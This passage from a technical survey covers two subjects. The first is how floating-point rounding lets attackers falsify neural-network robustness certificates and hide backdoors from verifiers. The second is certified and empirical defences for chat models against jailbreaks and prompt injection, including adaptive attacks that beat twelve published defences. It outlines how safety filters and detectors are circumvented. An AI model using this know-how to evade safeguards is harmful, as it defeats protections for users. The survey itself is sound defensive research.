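The input (0.6, 0.6) has an exact score of 1.2. Lowering both coordinates by ε lowers the exact score by 2ε, so the certified l-infinity radius is 0.35. A program that adds from left to right computes a score of 2 for this input and returns "positive". But if an attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.2, which is within the certified radius, the program computes a score of 0 and returns "negative". The certificate therefore doesn't hold for the program, even though it is correct for the exact classifier.

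Real formats keep more digits, about seven in the 32-bit format, float32, and about 16 in float64. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the main machine-learning libraries typically use float32 and that specialised chips may use 16 or 8 bits. They also show that rounding can break a basic property of a simple function. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

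### False certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands the problem to a commercial optimisation program. They adversarially trained one small network on MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, and one on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just certifies it.
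2. Use the verifier to find a point in the ball where the margin is almost as small as possible.
3. Make random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels of this point, and keep those that lower the margin the network actually computes.

They tried 32 images from each data set with five programs for computing the same convolutions, 320 cases in all, and found an adversarial example in 82. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

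The attack refutes certificates for the darkened images but not for the originals. Looser bounds also prevented false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to failing.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images. For a linear classifier, they moved the image towards the boundary by exactly the computed radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. On classifiers trained to separate two MNIST digits, this broke the certificate for up to 23.24% of images, depending on the digits. In one case, the attack had a length of 333.6087764918924, just under the certified radius of 333.6087764918925, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

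The computed length of the attack is also rounded. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the true length instead, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%, and the attack never succeeded on 34 of the 45 classifiers.

One attack on neural network verifiers finds an adversarial example, then runs the verifier with a radius equal to the example's computed distance from the original image. A verifier of the same type as MIPVerify wrongly certified that radius for 1,531 of 9,671 MNIST images on an ordinarily trained network. A user who certifies a round figure such as 0.1 would rarely choose a radius so close to the distance at which an adversarial example exists.

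Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how small these violations are. The target was the formally verified certifier of Tobler et al., which calculates with exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding can make its certificates false. Murray searched for false certificates near the decision boundaries of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The l2 radii depended on the number format:

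| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

Murray ran a PGD attack in float32 on every certified test image at the usual radii for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141) and found no false certificates. PGD could have missed some, but most images pass the check by far more than the rounding error.

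### Networks built to fool a verifier

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network with a hidden switch, a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1. With ω = 10¹⁷, the result depends on the order of addition even in float64. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the correct sum, 1, so the switch can turn on. The optimisation program inside MIPVerify rounds away the 1 because ω is so much larger, and gets 0, so the verifier treats the switch as permanently off.

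Zombori and colleagues added the switch to an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel is above 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is zero in every MNIST image, so the backdoor doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can trigger the backdoor in any image, so the network's robust accuracy at that radius is zero. MIPVerify reported that attacks could succeed on only 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

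A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but the attacker can spread it over many layers as smaller weights. The smallest ω tested, 2⁵⁴, is the product of 50 weights of about 2.1.

Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion is a simple defence. The two large weights then no longer cancel, so the switch either stays off permanently or turns on so strongly that the verifier can detect it. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. The change did not affect the network's accuracy. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

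A verifier with loose bounds can still issue a false certificate for a network built to exploit rounding error. Jia and Rinard did this to CROWN by setting one unit's bias exactly at the point where, by CROWN's bounds, the unit could never turn on. Rounding error in running the network was enough to turn it on.

Murray's construction works like the toy classifier above. It adds a constant of one to four million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants don't change. In float32, large rounding errors remain. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but some certificates for ordinary test images became false at the usual radii:

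| Data set | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

### Rounded noise in randomized smoothing

Cohen's theorem allows any base classifier, so rounding inside the network does no harm to a smoothing certificate. But the theorem also requires exact Gaussian noise, and Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, showed that rounding the noisy input can make the certificate badly wrong. Their base classifier checks whether the input x could have come from adding noise to a chosen number a. It answers 1 if the computer finds that

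> (x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. With three significant digits and a = 0.824, the noisy copies of a near 0.012 are all multiples of 0.001. A noisy copy of 0 can be 0.0123, because smaller numbers have finer steps. For x = 0.0123, the computer rounds x − a to −0.812, and adding 0.824 gives 0.012. This differs from x, so the classifier answers 0.

In ordinary floating point, with a = 210/255 ≈ 0.82 and σ = 0.5, the classifier returned 1 on practically all noisy copies of a but on only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a, but the smoothed classifier returns a different class at 0, which is 0.82 away and so inside that radius.

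Cohen's proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of nearby inputs, but in high dimensions rounding can nearly eliminate that overlap. For a CIFAR-10 image that is not mostly black, Voráček and Hein describe a second image that differs by at most 2/255 per colour value. With rounding, a noisy copy of the first image has at most about a two in ten million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

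They used this to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two groups. Smoothing certified all 1,000 at an l2 radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier for inputs near a known test set and an ordinary network for all other inputs.

This again requires a classifier built for the purpose. Jin and colleagues reported attacks on an ordinary smoothed MNIST model with success rates of up to 21.11%, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. They suspect the result was due to chance, because Jin and colleagues appear to have accepted any majority vote for a wrong class, however narrow, and tried many candidates per image. Jin and colleagues' own figures fit this explanation, since the highest success rate fell to 4.79% with 10,000 noisy copies per vote instead of 100.

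### Repairs and what they cost

An obvious repair is to subtract a small safety margin from every radius, but no fixed margin is always enough. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. (The radius itself was above 10¹⁶, so the relative error was still tiny.)

Outward rounding is reliable. The program calculates with intervals, as IBP does, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. When Jin and colleagues calculated radii this way and used the lower end of each interval, their attack no longer worked on any of the random linear classifiers they tested.

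A sound certificate also has to cover the rounding in the network itself. Murray's certifier therefore requires

> margin > L · ε + E

where L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. E is an upper bound on the combined effect of rounding at the image and at any other point in the ball. To make E smaller, the certifier can also run the network in float64 and measure part of the error. The table compares the cost in certified accuracy with that of GPUPoly, a verifier from the ERAN toolkit. "Exact" means that the certificate ignores rounding in the network.

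| Data set | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

GPUPoly certifies a smaller set of input changes, an l-infinity ball inside Murray's l2 ball. Its float32 figures are also slightly too high, because Murray's modified version doesn't account for all of the rounding error. The float32 version that ships with ERAN certifies almost nothing on the last two data sets.

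The large drop on CIFAR-10 comes from the task more than the network. CIFAR-10 images have a large l2 length compared with the certified radius, which makes the bound on the rounding error large. A network with the same architecture, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 0.36 percentage points. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate found in the attacks and certified nothing on the three sabotaged networks at the usual radii. The certifier takes 5 to 14 milliseconds per image on a laptop for the networks in the table. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates when it accounted for the network's rounding error.

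Integer arithmetic avoids rounding error as long as the numbers stay within range. If the toy program counted in tenths, it would compute 1,000 + 4 + 4 − 1,000 = 8 in any order. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the nearest grid point removes any error. Sound and complete verifiers exist for binarised networks, an extreme case of quantised networks (those with low-precision numbers). But researchers have studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones. Quantising a network's weights also changes the function it computes, so a certificate for the original network may not hold for the quantised one.

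For smoothing, Voráček and Hein use noisy images rounded to whole pixel levels. Their program draws these levels directly, using random integers and precisely computed probabilities, instead of adding noise and then rounding. In the example above, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, so the certificate no longer covers the point 0.82 away.

This repair adds almost no computing time if the program reuses the same noise for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds without the repair, 9.87 seconds with it and reused noise, and 31.70 seconds with it and fresh noise each time. Reusing noise leaves the failure probability α for each image unchanged, but several certificates may then fail together. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, certified accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

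### Soundness in deployment

Most current verifiers have not adopted these repairs. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and several others assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT uses outward rounding for its own calculations. ERAN and FMIPVerify also account for the network's rounding, but FMIPVerify was tested on images of only 7 by 7 pixels.

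Another approach is to translate the network into C code and run a general software verifier that models every bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 examples, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

To be sound, a verifier must also account for how the deployed program does its arithmetic. *TAO* (2025) points out that the order of additions can vary with the hardware and software, and that forcing identical results reduces speed and takes engineering work. An attacker can exploit this variation. Murray cites work by Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of addition or the number format, rather than by a pattern in the input. Such a network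 could behave well on the machine used for testing but badly on the user's.

Low-precision formats make the problem worse. BFloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, keeps only two to three significant digits, about as many as the toy computer. In float16, which keeps slightly more, neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly could certify a single image. Many chips reduce the error by multiplying in float16 but adding up the results in float32. Murray expects that modelling this method would make sound certificates possible at low precision, but the current proof does not cover it.

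## Certified defences for language models under adaptive attack

Researchers have also tried to certify chat models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

The methods used for images work poorly on text because text has no good measure of a small change. A prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker can't shift a token by 8/255 as they could a pixel value. A defender can count replaced tokens instead, but the count is a poor guide to whether a request is still harmful. Replacing "poison" with "feed" makes "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" harmless, while a page of added text may leave a request just as harmful. Certificates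 based on synonym lists rely on changes being subtle, but someone trying to jailbreak a model has no need to be subtle, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*.

A chat model's answer also has no fixed correct label. Researchers usually ask a second model whether the answer is harmful, or search it for phrases typical of a refusal. Both methods make mistakes. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) warn that several automated judges count a reply as a jailbreak when it only says that the question makes no sense. A guarantee that relies on such a judge covers the judge's verdict, which may differ from a person's.

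### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues, uses a safety classifier to filter prompts before they reach the chat model. To guard against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt, the filter deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. The classifier labels the full prompt and each shortened version as harmful or safe, and the filter rejects the prompt if any of them is labelled harmful.

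If the attacker added at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. The filter therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the classifier labels the original as harmful, regardless of which tokens the attacker added. The certified detection rate is therefore the classifier's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts.

On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, this rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the classifier and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from 120 test prompts, so the true miss rate could still be about 2.5%. It could be higher for requests unlike those in AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful training examples. Without the erasing, a 12-token adversarial suffix reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

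Variants of the method cover a block of text inserted anywhere in the prompt, or single tokens scattered through it. The certified rate stays the same, but the computation required rises steeply. Checking a safe prompt with DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. A 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with at most six tokens missing.

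More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Some false alarms are unavoidable because a safe prompt can begin with a harmful one. For example, "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" begins with "How do I kill a child", so if the classifier flags the shorter question as harmful, the filter also rejects the longer one.

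An attacker can leave the certified set by adding more than d tokens or by rewording the request until the classifier no longer recognises it. The proof also treats the prompt as a list of tokens, but users submit text. If the original prompt ends in "rain" and the attacker adds "bow", the system may encode "rainbow" as one token, so deleting whole tokens cannot restore "rain".

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

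SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing to chat models. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

The method works because the strings that automated attacks append to prompts often fail when a few characters are changed. GCG, a widely used attack, succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, both open models. Robey and colleagues reduced both figures to below 1% by using more than six copies with random character swaps. The defence can also make the model less accurate on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

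The certificate assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. The proof computes the probability that random changes alter at least k characters of the string, then the probability that at least half of the copies escape the attack. The certificate therefore covers only attacks that are already fragile, whereas Cohen's theorem for images holds for every perturbation in the ball.

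In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed, and found that it does not hold on Vicuna and Llama 2. The attack's success rate fell gradually as more characters changed but never reached zero, so they assume only that an attack succeeds on at most a share ε of the prompt copies with at least k changed characters.

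In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the system changes 24 characters in each copy. They choose k = 6 and ε = 5% based on measurements on Llama 2. Their bound gives each copy about a 93% chance of escaping the attack, and a vote over ten copies raises this above 99.9%.

The weak point is the 5% success rate, which is an average over many attack strings. Each string could be succeeding on 5% of its copies, in which case a vote would almost always block it, or 5% of strings could be succeeding on every copy, in which case a vote would not stop them. The average is consistent with both cases. It was also measured on existing attacks, and a new attack designed to survive random changes could have a much higher success rate.

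Robey and colleagues tried such an attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had more success with an attack that used full knowledge of the defence. It avoided a refusal on 32% to 38% of 50 requests, depending on the model, and they think the true vulnerability is greater because randomness makes the search harder. The result doesn't refute the certificate, which assumes that attack strings don't survive the random changes.

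The same attack was far more effective against four defences without randomness. On Llama 3, these defences refused at least 98% of the requests when the attacker had optimised against the undefended model, but none when the attacker optimised against the defended system.

### Certificates for replaced tokens

Chen and colleagues also certified safety classifiers against an attacker who replaces any d tokens of a harmful prompt. One version hides each token with 10% probability and runs the classifier on many copies. If the attacker replaces two tokens, both are hidden in only 1% of copies. In the worst case, the classifier answers "safe" on the other 99%. If the classifier flags a share p of the copies of the original prompt as harmful, it still flags at least p − 0.99 of the copies after the attack.

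A majority vote would certify nothing here, so the system rejects a prompt if even one copy in about 22,000 looks harmful. Raising this threshold to 10% reduces the certified radius to zero, because an attacker who replaces a single token controls 90% of the copies. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. Each certificate also requires a million copies and covers at most four tokens, even if every copy looks harmful.

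On 50 AdvBench requests, a similar system that replaces tokens at random certified robustness to an average of 2.02 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the classifier and 1.54 with Llama 3. These radii are small partly because the requests are short. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker can replace an average of 2.12 tokens before a request may stop being harmful. A classifier with a much larger radius would have to reject harmless prompts too.

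For attacks at the end of a prompt, the reported average with Llama 3 is 6.41 tokens. This figure counts replacements after the tenth token of a padded prompt, so it isn't a limit on the length of an added suffix.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger result, with 73.5% of harmful requests certified against any five replaced tokens. The system shows the model several copies of the request, each containing a random 70% of its tokens, and takes a majority vote.

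That figure is unsupported, because the theorem's condition differs from the one its proof derives. A replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, so in the worst case a single replacement decides the vote. Under the proof's condition, this setting therefore certifies nothing. Keeping only 10% of the tokens could certify up to six replacements, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, would fall from 67.9% to 34.2%. The defence may still be useful without a guarantee, since it cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests.

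*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scrambles copies of a prompt, repairs each copy with steps such as spell-checking or paraphrasing, and takes a vote. Its theorem shows that ten copies produce a refusal with 95% probability if the model refuses each copy with a probability of at least 89%. The guarantee doesn't specify which altered prompts it covers, and it assumes a refusal rate for copies of an attacked prompt that a certificate should establish. Lin and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant for the refusal rate to argue that enough scrambling will raise it to 89%. But the constant only limits how fast the rate can rise, so it can't show that the rate will rise far enough.

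### Adversarial training in embedding space

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every training example, which takes a lot of computation for text. Robey and colleagues estimate that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to the model to produce a single string. Many researchers therefore attack the embeddings, which are the vectors that a model's first layer produces from tokens. An attack can change these vectors by small amounts, so a few gradient steps are enough, as with PGD on images. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations of later layers in the same way.

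The attacked vectors usually don't correspond to any actual text, and a real attack may use tokens whose vectors lie far outside the ball used in training. Low loss inside the ball therefore doesn't guarantee that the model resists any particular set of prompts.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified attention model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The paper proves a bound on the model's error under attacks on its inputs after training on attacked embeddings. The bound grows with the length of the attack and the square of its size. It also grows if the embedding layer stretches some directions much more than others, since each direction contributes the fourth power of its stretching factor. The bound includes a constant that doesn't shrink, so it can't show that the error is close to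 zero.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves that, for simplified linear transformers, training on adversarial suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. To resist attacks four times as long, the trainer only has to double the length used in training. In experiments on real language models, the attack success rate rose with the ratio of √M to the training length. Training on shorter suffixes takes less compute, but the theorem gives no success rate for a real model and covers only suffix attacks.

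### The October 2025 attacks

Most published defences for chat models have no certificate and rely on tests against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the highest success rate from the new automated attacks and the assumption that failed.

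| Defence | Approach | Attack success | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | above 95% | Emphasis keeps the model on its task |
| RPO | Add a protective prompt tuned on known attacks | 98% | New attacks resemble known ones |
| Circuit Breakers | Train against known attacks | 100% | New attacks resemble known ones |
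| StruQ | Train against known attacks | 100% | New attacks resemble known ones |
| MetaSecAlign | Train against known attacks | 96% | New attacks resemble known ones |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | above 90% | Injections look suspicious |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% | Injections look suspicious |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test that an injection should disrupt | every case | An injection disrupts the test |
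| MELON | Second run with a different request | 95% | An injection acts the same way in both runs |

As Nasr and colleagues describe them, none of these defences certifies robustness over a stated set of prompts, so the attacks violated the defences' assumptions without disproving any certificate. MELON's paper has "provable defense" in its title, but the method works only if an injection triggers the same actions in both runs. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

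The automated attacks used a lot of computation and refined each attempt based on the system's responses. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

These rates measure whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through, which is much easier than succeeding on a single try. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. The rates also aren't comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used the test set from each defence's own paper.

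They did not attack erase-and-check or SmoothLLM. However, many of their successful attacks read like ordinary text, and SmoothLLM is weaker against such attacks. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts. Erase-and-check would still catch a recognisable harmful request with a short addition, but these readable attacks could disguise the request itself.

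### Later defences

*SecPO* (2026) trains a model against strong prompt injections that the training program generates, whereas MetaSecAlign trained only on weak ones. The highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against MetaSecAlign. This fits the experience with images, where training on weak or fixed attacks also failed. The 13.3% is an empirical figure and may rise under other attacks, as MetaSecAlign's rate did from 2% in its original test. *PIArena* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by providing a common platform for testing eight defences and models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

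Agents act through tools such as email, and a program around the model can control those tools. A theorem about that program can hold for any injected text, however the model reacts to it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves such a theorem, verified by the proof checker Isabelle. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the program permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse. An injection then can't cause any leak that a trusted reference agent would not also produce.

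The theorem covers injections that each trigger one tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey an injection, tools whose replies depend on the call, or an untrusted planner. The rule also limits what the agent can do. For example, if email is one of the removed tools, the agent can't read a web page and then email someone a summary.

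Other systems keep more tools available by having the model write its own restrictions, which ordinary code then enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this approach on 15 open models, most of them small. The restrictions allowed attacks on 14 of the models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. CaMeL has the model write a whole program, which failed to run in up to 68% of cases. Enforcing a bad rule doesn't help, so CapLite derives its rules from the tool descriptions and lets the agent change something only if the user's request names whom or what the change affects.
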